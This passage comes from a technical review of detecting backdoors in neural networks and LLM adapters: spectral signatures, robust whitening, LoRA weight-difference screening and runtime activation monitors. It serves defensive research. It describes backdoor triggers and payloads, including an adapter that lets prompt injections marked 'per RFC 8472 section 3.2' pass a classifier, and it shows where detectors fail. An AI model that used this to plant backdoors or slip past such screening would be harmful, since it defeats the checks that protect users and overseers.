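The projection is necessary because robust estimation needs on the order of $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and without the projection $k$ would be 4,096. Even with $k=50$ and 125 poisoned images among 5,125, the requirement would be about four million examples if the constants were 1. The theoretical guarantee therefore does not cover these experiments, and the evidence that the estimator works is empirical.

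The evidence for CIFAR-10 is good. In the attack with 125 single-pixel images, SPECTRE removed none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening, and 124 with robust whitening (the table above lists 122, from a different set of results). Ordinary whitening catches some poison because an example can be unusually far from the average overall even if no single direction has excess variance. Robust whitening also worked on other triggers. When the trigger was a faint pattern of stripes in 500 images, the top-direction method removed 19 of them and SPECTRE removed 493.

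### Quantum entropy scores

Once the data are white, the defender still has to turn each activation $\tilde h_i$ into a score. One option is its squared length, which treats all $k$ directions equally. Another is its squared projection onto the new top direction. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{tr}Q},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lambda_{\max}-1}\right).$$

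Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened data, including the poison, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. The matrix $Q$ gives each direction a weight that grows exponentially with its excess variance. When $\alpha=0$, the score is the squared length divided by $k$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha=4$, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with no excess variance. A direction with half the top direction's excess gets about 7 times that weight.

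They compared the scores on three attacks. In two of these, the attacker splits the poisoned images into groups with a different pixel for each and shows all the pixels together at test time, which spreads the poison over several directions. The table gives the number of poisoned images that remained after removal:

| Attack | Squared length ($\alpha=0$) | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=8$ | Top direction ($\alpha=\infty$) |
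|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 images | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 images | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 images | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the attack with 500 images, the poisoned activations were spread out along many directions. The top direction was 36 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned averages and did not separate the two groups well. Squared length worked because the poisoned examples were far out in several directions. With only 62 images, the poison stood out along a single direction, and including all the others mostly added noise. A defender doesn't know in advance which situation applies, so a score that does reasonably well in both is useful.

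### How many directions to keep

The number of retained directions $k$ matters more than $\alpha$. If $k$ is too small, the projection may remove the attacker's direction before whitening can reveal it. If $k$ is too large, clean activations are far from Gaussian in some of the retained directions, and the robust estimate fails. SPECTRE needed $k$ to be at most about 55 for an attack with 500 correctly labeled poisoned images, but at least 85 for a two-pixel attack with 31 poisoned images.

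No fixed value of $k$ satisfies both. Across Hayase and colleagues' attacks, $k=20$ removed 77% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, and $k=100$ removed 87% on average but 4% in the worst case. They therefore try many values. For each one, they remove the highest-scoring examples, whiten all the data using the covariance of the rest, and compute the average quantum entropy score. If the removed examples were poisoned, they should now stand out strongly and raise the average. Choosing the $k$ with the highest average removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case, nearly as good as choosing $k$ by knowing which examples were poisoned.

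SPECTRE removes examples from only one class, so it uses the same quantity to identify which class was attacked. It picked the right class in every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time. However, the procedure always picks a class, even if nobody has poisoned the data.

SPECTRE sometimes fails on CIFAR-10 too. Hayase and colleagues tried the three-pixel attack on nine other pairs of classes, with 125 poisoned images each. SPECTRE removed at least 108 of the poisoned images for four pairs and at most 47 for the other five. With dogs mislabelled as cats, it removed only one, and the attack's success rate rose from 53% before the defence to 67% after it. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned activations before the layer they examined.

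### The same detectors on traffic signs

An independent comparison suggests that the data set matters as much as the detector. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran both methods on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found between 78% and 100% of the poisoned images in each of 11 attacks. On GTSRB, it found more than 98% in four attacks, 39% in another, and none in the remaining four.

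Qi and colleagues attribute this to the activations of clean and poisoned images, which separate more clearly on some data sets than on others. Three of the four attacks that escaped detection were designed to reduce this separation, but SPECTRE found most of the poisoned images from the same three attacks on CIFAR-10.

SPECTRE may also have failed partly because it chose the wrong class to search. It found none of the poison in any of the three runs of each of these four attacks, as we would expect if it had searched a class that contained no poison. The older top-direction method, which searches every class, found between 43% and 99% of the poison in the same attacks.

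But searching every class discards many clean examples. If only one class contains poison, removing 1.5 times the assumed poison count from each of ten classes discards 15 times that count in total. With 43 classes, the total would be nearly 65 times the count, but some classes have too few images to remove that many. The top-direction method discarded between 18% and 50% of the clean traffic signs, depending on the attack.

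Qi and colleagues argue that defenders should stop relying on the separation between clean and poisoned examples that ordinary training happens to produce. Their alternative, confusion training, trains the network on the suspect data together with heavily weighted trusted images that have random wrong labels. This breaks the ordinary link between appearance and label but leaves the link between trigger and label intact, so the examples that the network still classifies as labelled are mostly poisoned. The method found at least 94% of the poisoned examples in every attack on both data sets, but it needs a set of trusted images, and the main tests used 2,000.

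### Settings for models of program code

Researchers who apply spectral signatures to code models often score each example along the top 10 singular vectors and remove 1.5 times the poisoned share of the data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether these settings work well by trying 28 combinations of the number of vectors (from 1 to 50), the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5) and the share removed (10% or 15%). The backdoored models summarise Python functions in a sentence, and the backdoor makes them output "This function is load from the disk safely."

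They tested every combination against three kinds of trigger at three poisoning rates. A fixed trigger is the same piece of inactive code each time, a grammatical one varies at random within a template, and an adaptive one depends on the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded after removal and retraining:

| Trigger | Share poisoned | Usual settings | Best settings |
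|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

Le and colleagues report an average improvement of 41.67 percentage points, but this covers only six of the nine scenarios, including one where attack success was zero under both settings. The average over all nine is 27.8 points. They also chose the best settings after measuring how well each attack survived, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do. The table therefore shows how much the settings matter, not what a defender could expect to achieve.

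Some patterns might carry over to new attacks. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the defence used one to three singular vectors, and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the failure on CIFAR-10, where weak poison ranked below ordinary variation. At 5% and 10% poisoning, using fewer vectors did better by 6 and 2 points, well within the margins of error. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% lowered the average attack success rate from 78% to 67%.

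Detection worked better with CodeBERT's activations for fixed and grammatical triggers, and with CodeT5's for adaptive triggers. The undetected poisoned functions were longer on average than the detected ones with CodeBERT, but shorter with CodeT5. Function length, as well as the trigger, evidently affected the scores.

Le and colleagues also looked for a measure that takes little compute and could replace retraining a model under every setting. The usual measure is recall, the share of the poison that the defence removes. They recommend negative predictive value, the share of the remaining data that is clean. Across all scenarios, its rank correlation with the defence's success was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for recall.

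There is a good reason to prefer it when poisoning rates differ. Removing 90% of the poison from a data set that is 10% poisoned leaves slightly more than 1%, and an untouched 1% attack already worked every time. But when the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ and the removed share $r$ are both fixed, the two measures are tied together by

$$\text{negative predictive value}=1-\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\text{recall})}{1-r},$$

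and so must rank settings identically. Changing $r$ from 10% to 15% makes little difference to this. It is therefore hard to see why, among the 5% attacks alone, the correlation was 0.57 for negative predictive value and −0.05 for recall. In any case, both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned, so they help researchers compare methods on test data and can't tell a defender whether a real data set is clean.

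A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1% poisoning. Going from 10 to 50 singular vectors cut attack success from 100% to 50% for the grammatical trigger and from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive one. The fixed trigger still worked every time. These round percentages probably come from very few test cases.

### Choices and symptoms

A defender who wants to use any of these methods has to make at least four choices without knowing where the poison is. Some mistakes leave signs in the examples that the method flags:

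| Choice | What can go wrong | Possible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Too early, the network has not yet amplified the trigger; too late, it may have merged the groups | The flagged examples share an obvious feature such as colour or length, or change completely from one layer to the next |
| Grouping | In a broad group, differences between topics or classes dominate; in a narrow one, there are too few examples | Most flagged examples belong to one ordinary subgroup, or the top directions differ between two halves of the group |
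| Number of directions | Too few can exclude the attacker's direction; too many can spoil the covariance estimate | A small change in the number replaces most of the flagged examples |
| Assumed poison count | Too low leaves poison behind; too high discards clean data | Examples just above and just below the cut-off look alike; or accuracy falls and small classes nearly disappear |

Assuming too few or too many poisoned images can do a lot of damage. If a class contains 500 poisoned images and the defender assumes 125, the method removes at most 188 of them and leaves at least 312, more than enough for the single-pixel attack to work. If the class contains 125 and the defender assumes 500, the method removes 750 images, at least 625 of them clean.

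None of these symptoms is conclusive, and a method can fail without showing any of them. A more direct check is to plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the data, retrain, and see whether the method finds it with the chosen settings. A miss would show that the settings are inadequate for a trigger of that strength, but a detection would be weaker evidence that they work, because a real attacker's trigger may be fainter or affect the activations differently.

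### What can replace the label

A model that generates text has no class labels, so it is unclear which examples to analyse together. In a classifier, grouping examples by label makes the clean examples in each group resemble one another and concentrates the poison. Without labels, the 125 poisoned images that shared a class with 5,000 clean ones would be spread among 50,000. The smallest visible shift would rise from 6.1 to 10.7 noise standard deviations even if the extra images added no new kinds of variation, and they would certainly add some.

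Le and colleagues simply removed a share of the whole data set. One could instead cluster the examples by the responses the model is supposed to learn. This should work well when the attacker wants a single response, but in that case counting repeated responses would probably find the poison without any spectral analysis. Clustering is much less helpful against a backdoor like Khilar's, where the model agrees with whatever the user suggests, because the poisoned responses have no common content.

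Examples can also be grouped by source. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) does this when many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client sends the average activation of its examples with the target label, and the server runs SPECTRE on these averages. Averaging 100 independent examples cuts the noise to a tenth but preserves any shift they share, so if all of a client's examples are poisoned, their shift becomes ten times larger relative to the noise. If only a tenth are poisoned, the gain disappears. A text collection could be grouped by website, account or annotator, although this method still uses class labels within each client.

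A filter that misses a little poison may also be inadequate if training never stops. Over 12,000 rounds of training with 3% of clients malicious, Wang and colleagues found that the attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they tried, though SPECTRE delayed this the longest. Wang and colleagues' own defence trains a second model from scratch on the filtered data and stops early, before the model learns the backdoor from the poison the filter missed.

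Existing detectors do poorly when the training data has no labels. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, adapted several of them to image models that learn from unlabelled data, and each found less than 26% of the poisoned examples on average. Detectors based on activations also lost much of their accuracy when the poison entered through fine-tuning, because poisoned examples stand out less in a fine-tuned model than in one trained from scratch. This is a concern for language models, which people usually adapt by fine-tuning.

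Pan and colleagues' method, which doesn't use groups, trains a model to have both a low loss on a small trusted set and a high loss on the suspect data. Clean examples in the suspect data resemble the trusted ones, so the two aims largely cancel out for them, while poisoned examples end up with a high loss. On unlabelled data, the method's average detection rate was 69 percentage points above that of the best existing method. The trusted examples don't need labels, but the defender has to be sure they are clean.

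## Screening weight changes and shared adapters

People who download a fine-tuned model or an adapter usually don't get the training data, so they can't search that data for poisoned examples. If they have the base model or the adapter file, they can still compute the weight difference $\Delta W$ and compare its spectrum with those of clean fine-tunes. Two 2026 studies did this for LoRA adapters, and both separated clean adapters from poisoned ones perfectly. But the features that worked best in one study were among the weakest in the other.

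### What subtracting the base model removes

A small change is easier to detect in the weight difference than in the full weights. Suppose the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 base matrix are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest singular value is then about $2\times0.02\times\sqrt{4096}=2.56$. By the spike formulas, a planted rank-one change produces an outlier only if its singular value exceeds half that value, 1.28. An edit with a singular value of 1 would leave the top of the full matrix's spectrum unchanged, but its singular value would be the only non-zero one in the weight difference. Small changes are even harder to detect in the full weights of real models, because their heavy-tailed spectra have no clear edge.

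Subtracting the base weights removes the base model's structure but doesn't provide a noise baseline. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix, so $\Delta W$ may have a noise-like bulk with spikes above it. *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) points out that an adapter's limited rank leaves no bulk for a spike to cross. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values, and the Marchenko-Pastur law does not predict how large each should be, so the baseline has to come from other adapters.

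### Singular values from two thin matrices

A LoRA adapter stores $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ is tall, $A$ is wide, $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant that the trainer chooses. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoid decomposing the full product by using the QR factorisation, which writes a tall matrix as a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular unit columns times a small square matrix $R$:

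$$B=Q_BR_B,\qquad A^\top=Q_AR_A\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad BA=Q_B\left(R_BR_A^\top\right)Q_A^\top .$$

Multiplying by $Q_B$ or $Q_A$ does not change lengths, so $BA$ has the same non-zero singular values as the small matrix $R_BR_A^\top$, which is 16 by 16 for a rank-16 adapter. Multiplying the small matrix's left singular vectors by $Q_B$ and its right singular vectors by $Q_A$ gives the singular vectors of the full update $BA$.

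The factor $\alpha/r$ multiplies every singular value equally. A tester who leaves it out will misjudge the relative sizes of two adapters with different values of $\alpha/r$, but not the proportions within each spectrum.

### Five summary statistics

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduce each matrix to five numbers. The first is the top singular value $\sigma_1$. The second is its share of the total, $\sigma_1/\sum_i\sigma_i$. The spectral entropy measures how evenly the singular values are spread:

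$$H=-\sum_i\pi_i\ln\pi_i,\qquad \pi_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Spectral entropy is highest, at $\ln r$, when all $r$ singular values are equal. The Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$, measures the overall size of the update. The kurtosis of the entries of $\Delta W$ is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

The first two rows below show updates of the same size, one spread evenly over four directions and the other concentrated in one. The last row shows the evenly spread update doubled. The kurtosis column is calculated as $3+6\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2$, which holds if the components of the singular vectors look Gaussian.

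| Singular values | Top value | Top share | Entropy | Frobenius norm | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 25% | 1.39 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 9, 3, 3, 1 | 9 | 56% | 1.12 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 25% | 1.39 | 20 | 4.5 |

A backdoor that concentrates the update would change the top share, entropy and kurtosis, while one that makes the whole update larger would change the norm but not those three measures. The top singular value rises in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. Kurtosis also rises when an update affects only a few neurons, which cannot be seen in the singular values. Entropy is comparable only between adapters of equal rank, because its maximum is 2.77 at rank 16 and 2.08 at rank 8.

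### A study in which concentration works

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues computed the five statistics for each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in layer 21, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. The poisoned adapters were trained on data with one of two triggers, the token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", in 1, 3 or 5% of the examples. For each model, the classifier correctly labelled all 50 benign and all 50 poisoned test adapters.

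They also measured how well each statistic works alone, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter has a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives averages over the four matrices:

| Model | Top value | Frobenius norm | Top share | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
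| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two measures of size perform worst on every model. When a statistic was lower in poisoned adapters, the team reversed its AUC, so 0.2 became 0.8. A statistic that does no better than chance would therefore score about 0.53 here. Because of the reversal, the table also doesn't show whether poisoned adapters were more or less concentrated, but the team reports elsewhere that the poisoned updates had more concentrated singular values and lower entropy.

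For the Llama adapters, they also listed the 20 tokens that the top singular direction of the attention-output update promotes most. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACKED", the backdoor's output, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 4.75 at 5% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, compared with 21 for benign adapters. So the top direction often promotes tokens related to the attacker's output when poisoning is heavy, but rarely does at 1%. The classifier must be using something else to detect the weakest attacks.

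### A study in which size works

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The backdoor makes the adapter classify an injection as benign if the injection begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the attack succeeded every time and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near 96%.

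The main comparison used 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each. Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of each update by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of one entry. The standard deviation of this figure across each adapter's 196 matrices separated the two groups perfectly. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the poisoned ones, in units of $10^{-4}$. The average norm had an AUC of 0.983. Measures of how strongly the top direction dominates had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64.

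Lelle concludes that these data "decisively" reject the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. One result in the same table is a reason for caution. In the feed-forward (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately after the attention step, poisoned adapters had lower entropy, meaning their singular values were less evenly spread, with an AUC of 0.917.

Entropy can fall while the top share stays the same. The spectra (6, 2, 2, 2) and (6, 5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a top share of 50%, but their entropies are 1.24 and 0.98. The backdoor may have concentrated the MLP updates in several directions instead of one. Lelle's results are evidence against a single dominant direction in this setting, but not against concentration in general.

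### What could explain the conflict

The poisoning rates were similar, but little else was:

| | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices tested | Four attention matrices in one layer | Four attention and three MLP matrices in each of 28 layers |
| Benign adapters | 450 per model, from eight data sets | 4, from one data set |
| Poisoned adapters | 150 per model | 30 |
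| Poisoned share of the training data | 1, 3 or 5% | 2.7 to 4.2% |
| What the backdoor does | Adds a new output, "HACKED" | Switches between two labels the task already uses |
| Strongest single features | Top share, entropy, kurtosis | Spread and average of norms |
| Weakest | Top value, norm | Dominance of the top direction |

The variety of the benign adapters probably explains much of the disagreement about norms. In Lelle's experiment, poisoning raised the spread of norms by about 4%. The rise was visible because the clean adapters shared one task and one training recipe, so they differed by less than 3%. Changing the rank from 16 to 32 raised the same statistic by about 20% in clean adapters. Eight different tasks could easily produce differences of more than 4%, which would hide a rise caused by poisoning.

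Sample size may partly explain the disagreement about concentration. One of Lelle's measures, the largest singular value divided by the average, is the top share multiplied by the rank, so the two studies tested the same feature. With only four clean adapters, an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.14, so it is compatible with the 0.75 to 0.83 that the other study found.

The location of the backdoor may matter too. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on triggered prompts and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last matrix of the MLP block in layers 18 to 21 cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the attention value matrices never cut it below 47%, whichever four layers Lelle chose. The backdoor evidently relied mainly on the MLP blocks. The adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues appear to have trained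 only the attention matrices of layer 21, so the whole backdoor had to fit into four matrices, which could well make it more prominent in each one.

The attackers' aims also differed. To print "HACKED", a model must promote a word that its ordinary task never uses, and a new singular direction is one way to do that, whereas a model that already chooses between "benign" and "injection" can reuse the direction that separates them. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because neither study tested both kinds of backdoor under the same conditions.

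### Could the tests be detecting something else?

A classifier can separate poisoned adapters from benign ones for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the data sets used to train their benign adapters, but not the clean data used to train their poisoned ones. If the two groups were trained on different mixtures of tasks, the classifier could have learned to recognise tasks. This is worth ruling out because detection was perfect even at 1% poisoning, where the payload is rarely visible in the top direction.

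The benign test adapters also came from only four of the eight data sets, and none of the four was SST-2, a collection of film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative. An adapter for such a narrow task might have a concentrated update even if no one tampered with it. The validation data, a random fifth of the calibration set, are somewhat reassuring because they covered all eight data sets and also separated cleanly. But an adapter for a task outside those eight could still cause a false alarm.

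Lelle's experiment controls the task, but norm spread does not measure whether a backdoor works. Adapters trained with three and five poisoned examples had norm spreads of 1.060 and 1.101, both above the highest clean value of 1.052, although the attack never succeeded on either.

The screen may be measuring contradictions in the training data. Lelle makes each poisoned example by copying an injection prompt, adding the trigger and reversing the label, and keeps the original in the data set. The model then has to give opposite answers to two nearly identical texts, which may require larger weight changes. Ordinary labelling mistakes in duplicated prompts could have the same effect. A useful control would be a set of clean adapters trained with a few such mistakes and no trigger.

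Gupta describes a more general version of this problem, in which comparing updates of different sizes detects how much a model was trained instead of whether it was trained to be misaligned. Rescaling the updates to the same norm removes this problem, but would also remove the signal that worked best for Lelle.

### Replications on other models

Lelle repeated the weight test on a larger model from the same family and a small one from another. The table shows the AUC of each feature:

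| Feature | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average norm | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, MLP only | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy, MLP only | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |
| Average entropy | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The feature that worked best on the small Qwen model was no better than chance on Llama and only a little better on the 7B model. Even the best of the 19 features Lelle tried caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned 7B adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. Detection was poor even though the attack worked better on the 7B model, where it succeeded 96% of the time with 15 poisoned examples, compared with 31% on the 1.5B model.

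The random seed explains most of the failure on the 7B model. In these experiments, a single seed determined the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and which examples were poisoned. Among adapters with the same seed, the norm spread varied by at most 0.027 across all poisoning levels, but between seeds it differed by as much as 0.064 at a single level. A defender who knew the seed could train a clean adapter with it and might see how the suspect adapter differs, but publishers rarely reveal such details.

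The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, a useless feature has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking every poisoned adapter above every clean one, and Lelle tested many features.

Thresholds also don't transfer between ranks. On Qwen 1.5B, the spread of norms separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones at both rank 8 and rank 32, but the cut-off from rank 16 would have missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A tester can correct for this by building a separate reference for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank.

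Concentration features may not transfer any better. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues obtained perfect results on three model families, but they fitted a new classifier for each one. When they compared more than 2,000 adapters, the model family affected the spectral statistics more than poisoning did. How separable the groups were also depended on the layer. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines four measures of separability, layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, and layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74.

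### New directions from ordinary training

Even a strong singular direction with no counterpart in the base model is not good evidence of tampering. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of models before and after ordinary fine-tuning. They call a singular vector $y$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i\cos(y,x_i)<\epsilon,$$

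where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the base matrix and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A vector can satisfy this condition even though the $x_i$ together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a largest cosine of only about 0.06 with any of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions among the top ten singular vectors of LoRA models trained for code, mathematics and text classification. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, they appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them. An intruder would therefore be more surprising in a model whose publisher claims to have fine-tuned every weight than in an adapter, though it might only mean that the publisher used LoRA and merged the result into the base model.

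The number of intruder dimensions depends on training choices unrelated to backdoors. Higher learning rates produced more of them, as did larger training sets, up to a point. With $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, a rank-2,048 adapter for mathematics had none, but with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, they appeared at every rank. Two honest publishers who use the same data can therefore release adapters with quite different spectra.

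A defender also can't identify a malicious direction by weakening it and checking whether the model still performs its task, because fine-tuning can produce new, strong directions that are nearly irrelevant to the stated task without anyone planting them. In one mathematics model, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the top intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability shrank by a third.

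Full fine-tunes raise a similar difficulty. Gupta models $\Delta W$ as independent noise plus a signal of rank $r$, and proves that, for a fixed total signal strength, a concentrated signal produces a spike in the spectrum but one spread evenly over enough directions does not. The test would distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tunes if only the harmful ones concentrate their changes. Gupta presents this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

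The hypothesis holds only if harmless fine-tuning keeps every direction too weak to be visible. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a direction becomes visible when its squared singular value exceeds only 1/4,096, or 0.024%, of the noise's squared Frobenius norm. Popular instruction-tuned models have singular directions for emoji use and image prompts, which suggests that harmless training often produces directions above this threshold.

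### A classifier that reads the whole adapter

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the weight differences themselves instead of choosing features by hand. They built a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters and used most of them for training. For Llama-2-7B, the input is the query and value updates from all 32 layers, about a billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer compresses these before the final layers classify the adapter.

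With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the network was 98% to 100% accurate on every combination of data set and attack in the main comparison. The triggers included rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Accuracy was also at least 98% on adapters for seven base models and on five variants of adapter training. An earlier detector that examines a model's responses to a set of queries reached 88% on film reviews but only 51% on instruction following, where chance is 50%.

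Sun and colleagues provide useful evidence about the conflict between the spectral studies. They sampled the benign and backdoored training sets from the same original data sets, so a difference in task is less likely to explain their results. Their network also succeeded with attention matrices alone, so a backdoor can evidently leave a trace there, even though Lelle found more change in the MLP blocks.

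The result doesn't show which property of the weights reveals the backdoor. A network with a billion inputs could use the singular values, the singular vectors or particular entries, and a spectral summary discards most of that information. Sun and colleagues report that their detector also works on attacks, training methods and ranks absent from its training data. The detector is probably a better starting point than a single spectral statistic for an organisation that already has thousands of labelled adapters.

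### Screening with a small clean reference

A tester without a large collection of clean adapters can train a few to match the suspect. The suspect's configuration file lists the rank, the scaling constant and the trained matrices, and its description usually includes the base model and the task. The clean adapters should share these settings but use several different seeds. Ideally they should also vary in learning rate and amount of data, since the publisher may not have disclosed either. The tester should preferably fix the features and thresholds before looking at the suspect, because with hundreds of matrices and several statistics for each, some values will look unusual by chance.

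Running the adapter provides a partly independent check. Lelle placed about 20 candidate phrases before known injection prompts and measured how much more effective the best phrase was than the average. When the list included any citation of an RFC (a type of internet standards document), a threshold on this difference flagged all 30 poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapters and none of the clean ones. The same threshold also classified every adapter correctly in smaller tests on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B.

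The phrase test depends on guessing something close to the trigger. Without any RFC citations in the list, it missed 5 of the 30 adapters. For a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", it could not separate the poisoned adapters from a clean one when the list contained nothing similar: the poisoned adapters scored 0.019 to 0.031 and the clean one scored 0.029. The weight test caught all five missed RFC adapters without guessing the trigger, but Lelle reports no weight test for the second trigger. The weight test added nothing on the 7B model, where the phrase test still worked.

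## Checking individual inputs while the model runs

A backdoor has no effect until someone sends the trigger, so an operator who checks inputs as the model runs can still catch a backdoor that file screening missed. But triggered inputs may be extremely rare, and the operator has to decide whether each input is suspicious before acting on the model's answer.

### Why live activations rarely show a spike

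One approach is to pool the activations of recent inputs and look for a spike in their covariance, but the spike shrinks when few of the inputs are triggered. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pool is shifted by $d$ noise standard deviations, the poisoned-example formula gives an extra variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$. In Zhong and Raghunathan's case study, the untriggered pool held 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones with similar wording. Adding 313 triggered prompts makes $\varepsilon$ one third, while adding only 10 makes it 1.6% and the extra variance 14 times smaller. The difference between harmful and harmless requests stays about as large, so it can easily dominate the leading components.

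Detection is even harder in real traffic. If one message in 10,000 contains the trigger, even a shift of 60 standard deviations adds only 0.36 to the variance. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions with ideal noise, that increase becomes visible in the spectrum after about 31,600 messages, by which time the attacker has used the backdoor about three times.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which detectors look for a concept in text. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, principal component analysis's F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.695 to 0.038. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that always catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives would score 0.70 and 0.04 on those two mixtures, with no change in its ability to tell positives from negatives.

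### Taking the directions from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch method needs no triggered examples because it takes its directions from the weight difference. If a trigger produces an activation with a large component along a right singular vector $v_i$ of that difference, fine-tuning has moved the output along the matching left singular vector $u_i$. A trigger plausibly creates such a pair. When training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one fixed input vector $v$, every gradient step is a column vector times $v^\top$, so the sum of the steps has rank one. This holds only roughly for a real trigger, which appears in many different prompts.

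The procedure has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones for two matrices, the attention output and the MLP down-projection. These write directly to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to.
2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors $u_i$ of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity $h^\top u/\lVert h\rVert$ between it and the residual-stream vector $h$ of any token.
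4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01, a margin for rounding errors.

Here the singular values are used only to select the directions. Keeping 20 directions seems to matter, because in the case study the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was the twelfth singular vector of one early attention-output difference. It separated them whether the underlying request was harmful or harmless.

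The published monitor widens a range whenever an input falls outside it. This suits a test of whether the method catches a trigger the first time it appears, but the monitor could then miss the same trigger the next time. An operator should probably widen a range only after someone has reviewed the flagged input.

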